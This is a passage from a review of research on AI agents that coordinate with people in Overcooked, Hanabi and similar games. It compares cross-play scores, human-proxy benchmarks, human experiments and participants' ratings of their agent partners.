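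Unfamiliar situations can still cause problems, because people create them all the time. Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration. In Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress when a human player did something as ordinary as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. These were not the agents in the table, but a person could easily disrupt them in the same kitchen where the cross-play gap was only 2 points.

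In OvercookedV2 the cooks do have something to communicate. In some kitchens only one cook can see the recipe, and pressing a button shows it to the other but loses a few points. Other kitchens have no button, and the cooks must work out a code during the game from whether each delivery was correct. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative. In the simpler of the kitchens without a button, self-play agents averaged 145 with their training partners and −81 in cross-play. Adding situations raised the cross-play score only to −55, while other-play reached −3 and fictitious co-play reached 6.

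After those 2025 results, Chirra and colleagues reported in November 2026 that policies written as code by the language model Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play in the same kitchen. Policies written by language models also had the best cross-play score in all six of the new kitchens, but they were not tested with human partners.

### Building an imitated Hanabi player

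The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge replaces those partners with imitations of people. Dizdarević and colleagues built four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player games. Each began as a clone of human play. Then came 5 billion steps of self-play, in which training minimised

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

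*L*_game is the usual reinforcement learning objective, which pushes the policy towards higher scores. *D*_KL measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have drifted from the clone's, and is zero if they are identical. The weight λ, which was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies, sets how much that drift matters.

The extra training almost eliminated games that ended with a score of 0, which had been common among the clones.

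| Proxy | Players | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy | Average score, proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 11.42% | 0.10% | 22.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 17.70% | 0.04% | 22.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 75.82% | 0.34% | 20.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 66.02% | 0.20% | 21.21 |

The researchers then checked whether the stronger players still resembled people. In two-player human games kept out of training, the clones matched the human move 67% of the time and the proxies 63%, and the human move was among the proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time. In three-player games, the clones matched 51% of moves and the proxies 44%. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. The researchers annotated one game move by move and found that the proxies followed the H-group conventions on 88% of moves. Most of their errors came from applying the wrong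 convention, as a person might.

They also paired proxies with clones as a check. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. This shows that the proxy kept conventions the clone could follow, but it is weak evidence of human-likeness, because the proxy started out as that clone and training penalised it for changing. The averages for hints and known cards are also coarse, because two players can hint equally often but mean different things by their hints.

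### How other agents scored with the proxies

The challenge allows each entrant one run of 1,000 games, registered in advance, so nobody can keep adjusting an agent until it suits these particular proxies. Entrants may use 3,079 released human games. The average scores of the first agents were:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
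| Agent trained to partner a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone plus self-play, as for the proxies | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *The proxies themselves* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

Off-belief learning won the two-player contest without any human data. The clone, trained on the small public set of games, came last in both contests, even though it predicted human moves better than any other entrant in the challenge's separate test. The agent trained to partner a clone predicted human moves very badly.

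DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games. Its median two-player score was 0 with either prompt, so at least half of those games ended with all three lives lost. Ramesh and colleagues report an average of 14.2 for the same model in two-player games with a copy of itself, but they let teams keep their points after losing the last life. Language models have since improved greatly at this test, at least when they write a policy instead of choosing each move. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, code that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without being given a description of the conventions averaged 19.34 with the two-player proxies.

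### What a proxy leaves out

A proxy can resemble only the players whose games it imitates. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* compares the challenge's released two-player games with 425 others from the same website. The released games average about 23 points, and none scored below 13 or ended with the team losing all its lives. The other games, which were not filtered by score, average 18.52, and 87 of them, about a fifth, scored lower than any released game. The much larger collection used to build the proxies also averages about 23. A partner that scores zero in fewer than one game in 250 is convenient for testing, but it may be steadier than many real players on that site.

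People also differ, but two networks per game size have to represent all of them. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that their records contain many styles, and that a proxy takes the history of the game into account, so a strange move from its partner affects what it does next. This captures some of the ways people react within a game, but the network doesn't change between games. A person who has played ten games with an agent may have worked out what its odd hints mean, or may have given up on it.

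Simmons and colleagues build partners that imitate human limitations instead of human records. These constrained agents see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, need more time to press a key, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. Each has its own delays and sensitivity. The researchers compared the agents' solo play with that of 20 people. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, constrained agents 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. The constrained agents were closer to people than ordinary agents were on 15 of 22 features of play. But they left both controls alone only 31% of the time, while people and ordinary agents did so 45% of the time. They also varied much less than people did in how long they held down the main engine, so giving each agent its own reaction time did not reproduce the differences between people.

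### Is a strengthened proxy still human?

Reinforcement learning makes a proxy a more reliable player by making it play less like the humans in the recorded games. Dizdarević and colleagues measured this by training several two-player agents from one clone, using different values of λ. The clone averaged 19.53 when paired with a copy of itself and matched 67% of human moves.

With λ at 0, the agent scored better than the clone in self-play, but it did so by playing differently from humans. It matched only 33% of their moves and coordinated poorly with the clone. With λ at 0.13, the self-play score peaked at 23.42, and the agent matched 61% of human moves. With λ at 0.7, the match was back to 67%, but 113 of 5,000 games ended with a score of 0. No setting simply makes the agent a better human player, so the researchers choose how much resemblance to give up for reliability. Some of what they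 give up is probably human error, which any partner of a real human would have to cope with.

Cloning itself may also lose some human conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* examines the finesse, an H-group move in which a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another. In 193 such plays by people, the chance of failure based on literal information alone was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with off-belief learning agents but lost the ones specific to people. Those clones are not the challenge's proxies, which may have kept more of these conventions. If the proxies did lose such moves, the penalty for drifting from the clone would not restore them.

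Dizdarević and colleagues say that validating their human proxies ultimately requires games with people, to compare how well people do with a proxy and with another person.

### Whether the rankings would survive contact with people

Tests with different artificial partners give conflicting results. Chirra and colleagues paired two-player Hanabi agents with agents from separate runs of the same method, with the challenge's proxies, and with Will-Hanabi, a program from the Hanabi community that they set to follow the simplest level of the H-group conventions.

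| Agent | Same method, other runs | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play with entropy regularisation | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Plain self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |

The agent with the best score in the first column has the worst in the second. Its training runs produce almost the same way of playing, which doesn't suit the proxies. The two stand-ins for human players also give different results. Level-4 off-belief learning and Fable's code do about equally well with the proxies, but with Will-Hanabi, Fable's code scores almost three times as much as off-belief learning. These rankings can't all match the one that people would produce, and possibly none does.

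Some researchers test the same agents with both a clone and people, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). But Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely check directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people, and they have designed an experiment to do so. Each of 100 participants will play Lunar Lander alone for 20 games, then play 20 games with each of the four kinds of agent in random order, then play another 20 alone. The experiment will use ten separately trained agents of each kind, so that one lucky training run can't decide the result. Participants will also rank the agents and say whether each one adapted to what the participant was trying to do.

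The study had ethical approval but had not taken place when the paper appeared in October 2026. It will test first encounters, since 20 games with an agent last only a few minutes. The game depends on timing, and partners have no hints to interpret. Even if cross-play predicts the human ranking in this game, it might not do so in Hanabi.

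## Experiments that record the score of human-agent teams

Since 2019, several research groups have paired their agents with people in simulated kitchens and recorded the score. In almost every case, teams with the group's own new agent scored highest. That result is less informative than the size of the lead, which agent came second, and whether tests with artificial partners would have predicted the ranking.

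### Practising with a model of people

When Carroll and colleagues introduced the research version of Overcooked, they wanted to know whether an agent cooperates better with people after practising with a model of people. One of their agents learned by self-play and another by population-based training in a population of three, so neither practised with humans or a model of them. They hoped for better results from a third agent, which practised with a behaviour clone, a model trained to imitate human play.

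In most kitchens, an agent that trained with the clone from the start never learned to play well and left the clone to earn the points. The researchers therefore started the agent in self-play and gradually introduced the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where the pair scores nothing if either cook is idle.

The researchers first tested the agents with a human proxy, which was a separate clone (a model trained to imitate human play). The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone as its partner did much better, though it scored lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself, which the researchers used as an upper benchmark.

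They then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played with only one kind of agent, for 400 timesteps in each of the five kitchens. Teams with the clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as teams with the best rival agent in the other two. Over all kitchens, their lead was statistically significant, with p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against population-based training. (p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the agents were equally good.) In some kitchens, these teams also outscored pairs of people.

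The agents ranked in roughly the same order as in simulation, but the effect was weaker with people. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried its soup right and then down, even if somebody was standing in the corner. A person could work this out and keep clear, but the proxy couldn't. Adapting in this way helps the least flexible agents most, which narrows the gap.

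Slight differences between the agents used in the simulations and those that played with people may also explain the results. After the experiment, the researchers improved their training settings and updated the simulation results, but they didn't repeat the games with people.

The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games before the main analysis. Some were incomplete or had a person who did nothing, but in many the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With all the data included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06), while the lead over population-based training remained. Excluding those games makes sense for measuring how well an agent works with a willing partner, but less sense for predicting how it will cope with anyone who might play with it.

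### Many artificial partners and no human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, beat the clone-trained approach with a method called fictitious co-play, which uses no human recordings for training. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different habits. They kept three snapshots of each: one untrained, one that earned about half its final reward, and one fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 snapshots. The snapshots no longer learned, so only the new agent adapted.

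Training with the weaker snapshots raised the new agent's scores considerably. Its teams with a human proxy delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version trained with only the finished partners. The difference was even larger with untrained partners, 8.6 soups compared with 1.0.

For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned 10 cents per dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 dishes, or a little over three per game across all the agents.

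Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any rival, including an agent trained with a clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment (p < .001 in each comparison). The version trained without the weaker snapshots also made far fewer deliveries with people, so here the tests with artificial partners had correctly predicted which version would be better.

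The fictitious co-play agent also shared some habits with people. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as the participants did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Carroll and colleagues had seen such a preference cause problems in Asymmetric Advantages, where their self-play agent waited at its usual pot while the person filled the other one.

Strouse and colleagues also asked people which of their last two partners they preferred. People preferred the fictitious co-play agent to every other agent tested, though they preferred it only narrowly to the clone-trained agent (p = .047). The clone-trained agent and an agent from a co-trained population of 32 didn't differ significantly in deliveries, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003).

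Human data may still be useful. The clone in this experiment learned from about 12,000 timesteps of human play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, and both amounts are small. Fictitious co-play beat an agent that had practised with a rough model of people, but an agent that had practised with a better model might have been harder to beat.

### Self-play in many kitchens

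Both experiments seemed to confirm that self-play was the problem, because it lets an agent settle on conventions that a stranger doesn't know. But Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might force a single agent to learn more general ways of coordinating if it had to learn to cook in arbitrary kitchens.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent practised only with copies of itself, but in constantly changing kitchens. A program took the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, placed the pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random, and made sure the cooks could still make soup. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of training for use as a test.

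An agent trained in a single kitchen can rely on a fixed routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing the button. That routine fails when the pot moves, so an agent trained across many kitchens has to learn something closer to "fetch an onion and cook it". The researchers give the example of two ordinary self-play agents in Counter Circuit. One had learned to circle clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and they struggled to work together. An agent trained across many kitchens could work with either.

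The human experiment had 80 participants, 40 in the Counter Circuit kitchen and 40 in the Coordination Ring kitchen. They played games of 200 timesteps with each kind of agent in random order. Teams with the cross-environment agent, which had never trained in either kitchen, scored significantly higher than teams with a fictitious co-play agent that had trained there (p < .001).

This result considerably weakens the case against self-play. At least in Overcooked, much of self-play's weakness seems to come from training in one kitchen, where an agent sees too few situations. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that extra situations closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play.

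E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training) got the highest score with people, ahead of the cross-environment agent. It is another form of self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action.

The ratings produced a different ranking from the scores. After each game, participants answered seven questions about their partner, and they rated the cross-environment agent above E3T. A fine-tuned version of that agent, with 100 million extra timesteps of training in the test kitchen, scored lower than E3T but received significantly higher ratings (p < .01).

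Jha and colleagues think this happened because their agent collided with people less often than any other and tended to get out of their way, even when doing so lowered the score. It also adapted to what people were doing, which meant fewer soups when a person's plan was poor. E3T, which had been trained in the test kitchen, may have focused more on the score.

A first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners failed. When the researchers added E3T's partly random partner to their training, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination needs a larger network and longer training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports more success with a method called CECP, which had the highest score and adaptability rating in a test with 73 people.

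### A partner who is often out of sight

In those experiments, both cooks could see the whole kitchen. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used a burrito kitchen in which each cook, human or agent, saw only the seven-by-seven square of cells around it, so a partner could walk out of view.

The researchers call their method PIP, for Predicting Intention of Partner. It has two parts:

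- **Generated partners.** A model learns from recorded games between artificial agents and then produces new partners for practice. During its training, it learns from a version that sees what both cooks see, which helps it tell apart behaviours that look alike from one cook's viewpoint.
- **Running estimates.** While it plays, the agent estimates where its hidden partner is, where it will be up to 20 timesteps later, and what it is likely to do.

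Both parts helped when the agent played with artificial partners. In the most open kitchen, an agent with neither part averaged 163 points. The new way of generating partners raised the average to 182, and adding the estimates raised it to 249.

In the human experiment, 66 people played one two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The other two agents were GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners, and GOAT, which searches for generated partners that are hard for it to work with. Each delivery in this game earns 20 points plus 20 per ingredient and a tip, so the scores aren't comparable with those from Overcooked.

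| Agent | Artificial partners, average of four kitchens | People | Ranked first by | Overall rating, out of 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIP | 120 | 476 | 73% | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 81 | 370 | 12% | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 72 | 356 | 15% | 3.45 |

The three tested agents ranked in the same order with artificial partners as with people. The artificial partners had strong preferences, such as for washing plates or avoiding it, and none of the tested agents had practised with them. But PIP outscored GOAT by 48% with these partners and by only 29% with people. This comparison is rough because the games differed in length, though it is consistent with the weaker effect that Carroll and colleagues found.

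GOAT and GAMMA rank in opposite order on score and ratings. Their scores differ by 15 points, less than the standard error of either average, so they may be equally good at earning points with people. The evidence for PIP's lead is much stronger, because it was significant against both other agents on score, on preference and in all six categories of the questionnaire.

### Would cross-play have picked the winner?

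Usually it would. The table shows which agent came first in each experiment. Depending on the study, the artificial partners include human proxies, partners from separate training runs and partners from other methods.

| Study | Unfamiliar artificial partners | Score with people | Ratings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained agent | Clone-trained agent | Not reported |
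| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious co-play | Fictitious co-play | Fictitious co-play |
| Jha and colleagues | Cross-environment, fine-tuned | E3T | Cross-environment, both versions |
| Yang and colleagues | PIP | PIP | PIP |
| Kang and colleagues | State blocking | State blocking | State blocking |

The last row refers to an experiment by Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Their method produces varied partners by making some situations unattractive to them. A partner in training loses reward for coming close to a chosen situation *s̃*, so that its reward at each step becomes

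$$\tilde r = r - \alpha\,\frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde s\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ is the situation the partner has just reached, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, a partner penalised for using a particular corridor has to find another route to the pot. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, and it receives no information about which situations they avoid. In Counter Circuit, leaving out these partners lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 38.

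Forty people played 35 one-minute games each, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, both with people and with a human proxy. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best rating for teamwork.

The rankings differ below first place. The next table shows Kang and colleagues' results averaged over the five kitchens. It leaves out cross-environment cooperation, for which they don't give the number of deliveries with people.

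| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Deliveries in games with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State blocking | 306 | 279 | 2.9 |
| Plain self-play | 280 | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 222 | 224 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 188 | 126 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 148 | 153 | 1.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 102 | 108 | 2.1 |

The maximum-entropy method trains a population of partners with a bonus for varied behaviour. This method and E3T have the two lowest cross-play scores, but with people E3T ranks second and the maximum-entropy method third. Plain self-play ranks second when agents are paired with copies of themselves, but last with people. Across the six agents, there is almost no rank correlation (about 0.03) between cross-play score and deliveries with people.

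Averaging explains part of this. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can make soup separately, plain self-play earns 499 points in cross-play. Without that kitchen, plain self-play would come last in cross-play, as it does with people, but fictitious co-play would still be second and E3T fifth. It is also unclear whether the last column counts the whole team's deliveries or only the agent's, because Kang and colleagues' description fits both.

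In Jha and colleagues' experiment, E3T also does better with people than expected from its cross-play score. This may be because E3T trains with a partner that acts at random part of the time, which prepares it for people's erratic play. Two E3T agents from separate runs may still have conflicting habits, which lowers their cross-play score, but a person can learn the agent's habits during the game. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, cross-play between runs underrates agents whose main strength is coping with an unpredictable partner.

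Another reason for the disagreement is that studies sometimes give different agents the same name. Strouse and colleagues trained their fictitious co-play agent for a billion timesteps with 96 partners, a third of them untrained. Kang and colleagues trained their version for 30 million timesteps with 30 partners, all of which had already trained for at least 10 million. Its poor result with people is therefore weak evidence about the original agent.

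### A game in which the total counts both players

Road users don't share every outcome, unlike cooks in Overcooked, who share every point. In July 2026, researchers reported on a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, with data from 3,456 interactions among 96 people. Five language models coordinated poorly in the game. Adding three norms raised the total score nearly fourfold, to 43% above that of human pairs.

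As in the Ultimatum game, the two players' combined score can track compatibility better than one player's own score. If an agent gains 2 points by forcing its way through and the other player loses 5, the combined score falls by 3.

The total still doesn't show whether the split was unequal, such as when one player gives way every time. A total above that of human pairs is therefore good evidence that the agents coordinate efficiently, but it doesn't establish that they behave as people do.

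### How far the human results can be trusted

All the encounters in the kitchen experiments were short. Yang and colleagues' participants spent two minutes with each agent. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, each person spent five minutes with each method, spread over five kitchens. Jha and colleagues used an agent from a different training run in every game, which prevents one lucky run from deciding the result but also prevents people from getting to know a partner. These experiments are good tests of first encounters, but they can't show whether people would come to like an agent more or less after an hour.

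The range of tasks is also narrow. Most of the evidence comes from the same five small kitchens, and Jha and colleagues tested people in only the two hardest. That choice is sensible when games with people are expensive, but an agent that leads in those two might not lead in others. Success in kitchens that both cooks can see in full is weak evidence of success in a game with hidden information, such as Hanabi.

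Many of the participants were strangers working for pay. Strouse and colleagues' participants earned more on average from the bonus for dishes than from the $4 basic fee. The bonus gives people a good reason to try, but it may also make them like whichever partner earns them the most. Someone playing for fun might care more about not being pushed around. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, and they acknowledge that cultural habits could affect how people play and how they judge a partner.

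In each of the kitchen experiments, the researchers tested a method of their own. They took some precautions, such as hiding the agents' identities and varying the order, but it is hard to put as much effort into a rival's method as into one's own. Kang and colleagues, for instance, used earlier test results to choose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, but mostly left the rival methods at standard settings. Jha and colleagues' finding that E3T outscored their own agent is more convincing because they had nothing to gain from it.

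The hardest problem is that people make up for a poor partner. If an agent blocks the corridor, the person walks around it, and if it only fetches onions, the person does everything else. This extra work raises the team's score, which can be high even when the agent does very little. Carroll and colleagues found this in one position in Asymmetric Advantages, where their clone-trained agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

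A team's score would be easier to interpret if we knew what the person could have earned alone. Carroll and colleagues roughly estimated this when deciding which human recordings to discard. For Coordination Ring, they estimated 150 points in 1,200 timesteps, or about 50 in a 400-timestep game. By that estimate, a team that scores 60 in 400 timesteps has gained little from having a second cook. Solo games before and after the team games, as Simmons and colleagues plan, would also show how much of any improvement comes from practice.

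## Experiments that compare the score with people's opinion of their partner

A person who keeps making up for a poor partner may reach a good score and still dislike the partner, so researchers have to ask people for their opinion. In 2021, Siu and colleagues asked 29 people about two Hanabi agents they had played with, Other-Play and SmartBot. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, while SmartBot follows handwritten rules. In self-play, Other-Play averaged about 24 points and SmartBot about 23. The researchers had expected people to prefer Other-Play.

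After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end, on scales from 1 to 7.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), though 29 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Participants clearly rated the agents differently, and on average they favoured SmartBot on all seven questions comparing the two, including which one they preferred, trusted more and understood more. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own article about the experiment says that all 29 clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper claims only an average preference.

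Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games with each agent, they earned totals of 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

Most of the hostility to Other-Play came from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 judged it much more harshly than the other ten, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. After giving Other-Play several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

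People were split on which of the two agents took more mental effort to play with. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it, so a low workload wasn't necessarily a good sign.

### Eight agents and 241 people

SmartBot and Other-Play differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what people disliked. In their 2025 follow-up, Siu and colleagues therefore tested eight agents with 241 people. Three were trained with off-belief learning, at levels 1, 2 and 4. The others were Other-Play, SmartBot, a simpler rule-based agent called HolmesBot, Any-Play, which was trained to work with varied partners, and an agent that chose its moves at random.

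Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner who helped them score. The teamwork rating is the sum of six of the answers they gave after each set of games. These covered teamwork, how well the participant and the agent understood each other, trust, predictability and future performance. The rating's reported range is 0 to 35.

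They also wanted to know which properties of an agent predict this rating before any person has played with it. They had the agents play 125 games in each pairing and measured their scores and their choice of moves.

One measure of the moves is action entropy, which describes how varied they are. A two-player Hanabi game has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting at any of five colours or five ranks. If an agent uses action *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

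$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

This is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing, and about 3 for one that uses all 20 actions equally often.

Another measure is how often the agent takes a dominated action, which is one that is worse than some other available action whatever the partner does. The researchers looked only one move ahead and counted two kinds: discarding a card that is certain to be playable given the agent's information, and playing a card that is certain not to be. The table shows the first kind as a share of the agent's turns.

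| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score with other methods | Action entropy | Discards of known playable cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 0.0% |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 0.1% |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 0.1% |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 0.4% |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 0.2% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 0.1% |
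| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 0.5% |
| Random agent | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.1% |

The next table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team's score with the person | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
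| Cross-play score with other methods | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Discarding a known playable card | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Playing a known unplayable card | 0.332 | 0.058 |
| Playing a known playable card | 0.421 | 0.166 |

The team's game score is a surprisingly weak predictor of how people rate their partner. When the random agent is excluded, a score ten points higher was associated with a rating only about two points higher, even though players earned money for those points. In Hanabi, people can't talk to their partner or see its face, so they have little besides its moves and the score to base an opinion on.

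### Does self-play predict ratings better than the team's own score?

Siu and colleagues found that an agent's average score with other agents predicts its rating better than its score with people does, which they call perhaps their most surprising result. With all eight agents included, this holds for self-play scores (0.447, against 0.350 for scores with people). Without the random agent, self-play scores predict the rating slightly worse than scores with people do (0.168 against 0.203).

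The random agent has this much influence because it averages 1.2 points in self-play, while the other seven average between 20 and 25. A straight line fitted to all eight mostly reflects people's dislike of a partner who plays at random. That dislike is unsurprising, and knowing about it doesn't help a designer choose between two competent agents.

The researchers also cite cross-play between runs of one method, which correlated with ratings at 0.234 with the random agent excluded. That figure covers only the five learned agents, because SmartBot and HolmesBot don't come from training runs. The 0.203 correlation for the team's own score covers seven agents, so the two correlations come from different sets of agents and people.

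Even with the same agents, the comparison would be slightly biased against the team's score. The self-play score is averaged over many games, which removes most of the luck of the deal. A participant's score comes from only three games, and luck in those games weakens its correlation with anything else. A fairer comparison would use the correlation between the agents' average scores with people and their average ratings.

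### What eight agents can support

The 241 participants produced 482 teamwork ratings, but self-play score, entropy and the rate of dominated actions are each averaged per agent, so each measure has only eight values, or seven without the random agent. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise but would not increase the number of agents. If each agent's average rating counted as one observation, a correlation across seven agents would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

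Even seven overstates the variety of agents, because three of them come from off-belief learning. These three received some of the highest ratings and have the highest entropies apart from the random agent. People may therefore like varied moves, or they may like something else about off-belief agents. A joint analysis intended to separate the measures gave unstable results because the measures were too strongly correlated.

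The correlation between entropy and rating also depends heavily on which agents are included. Adding the random agent, which has the most varied moves and the lowest rating, changes the correlation from 0.301 to −0.086. The strongest correlation in the analysis, for instantaneous coordination, has a similar weakness. This measure captures how much one player's action reveals about the partner's next action. The researchers fitted a curve that rises and then falls, and the shape of such a curve can be adjusted to fit a handful of agents.

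The results for off-belief learning are more useful than any of these correlations. Its level 4 agent had the highest self-play score and was among the best-liked, so learned agents can be popular. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest cross-play scores with other methods, but people gave them low ratings and scored less with them than with off-belief agents. Choosing agents by this kind of cross-play would therefore have favoured worse partners for people. The researchers caution that cross-play scores depend heavily on which agents are in the pool.

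The 2025 experiment did not clearly reproduce the 2021 preference for SmartBot, as participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play comparable teamwork ratings. A likely reason is that a smaller share of the participants were experienced players. In 2021, about two-thirds were experienced, and only those players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and many had never played before.

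### Moves that people find senseless

In the 2025 paper, with the random agent excluded, teamwork ratings were 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale, for each one-percentage-point increase in the rate at which agents discarded cards they knew were playable. Siu and colleagues write that the increase "causes" the drop, but they correlated the rates of existing agents and didn't change any agent's rate to test the effect.

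The figure is also an extrapolation, because none of the seven agents had a rate above 0.5%. An agent takes about 30 turns in a full game, so at 0.5% it would make such a discard once in six or seven games, and participants played only four games with each agent. Unless the agents made this mistake much more often with people than with each other, most participants never saw it, so it can't explain most of the differences in ratings.

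The line does not extend to the random agent, whose rate of such discards was 4.1%. At 9 points per percentage point, its rating would be 37 points lower than that of an agent that never makes them, a gap larger than the whole rating scale. When the researchers included the random agent in the calculation, the slope fell to 2.5 points per percentage point.

A button in the game, labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", provides better evidence because its presses concern single moves instead of averages over whole agents. The researchers told participants to press it whenever a move seemed questionable, and deliberately didn't explain what that meant. Of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, 43% were for a card the agent knew to be unplayable. In games between agents, such moves make up only about 1% of the learned agents' turns. People therefore seem to notice these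 mistakes and object to them.

Only 13% of presses after discards concerned a card that the agent knew was playable. Most of the moves people questioned were therefore not dominated in either sense. Some may have followed unfamiliar conventions, or been sensible moves whose benefit came later. Removing dominated actions from an agent would probably make it less irritating, but people would still object to many of its moves.

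### Warmth in a game about coins

Hanabi players share every point, so a partner can be incompetent but not selfish. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used Coins, a game where selfishness is possible. Two players of different colours move around a small room and pick up coins, each of which matches one player's colour. Under the original rules, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player is tempted to take every coin, though they do better together if both take only coins of their own colour.

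The researchers trained agents by self-play to maximise

$$U = r_{\text{self}}\cos\theta + r_{\text{other}}\sin\theta$$

The two *r* terms are the agent's points and the other player's points, and θ sets how much the other player's points count. At 0° the agent is rewarded only for its own points, and at 45° both players' points count equally. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin, while the prosocial ones learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

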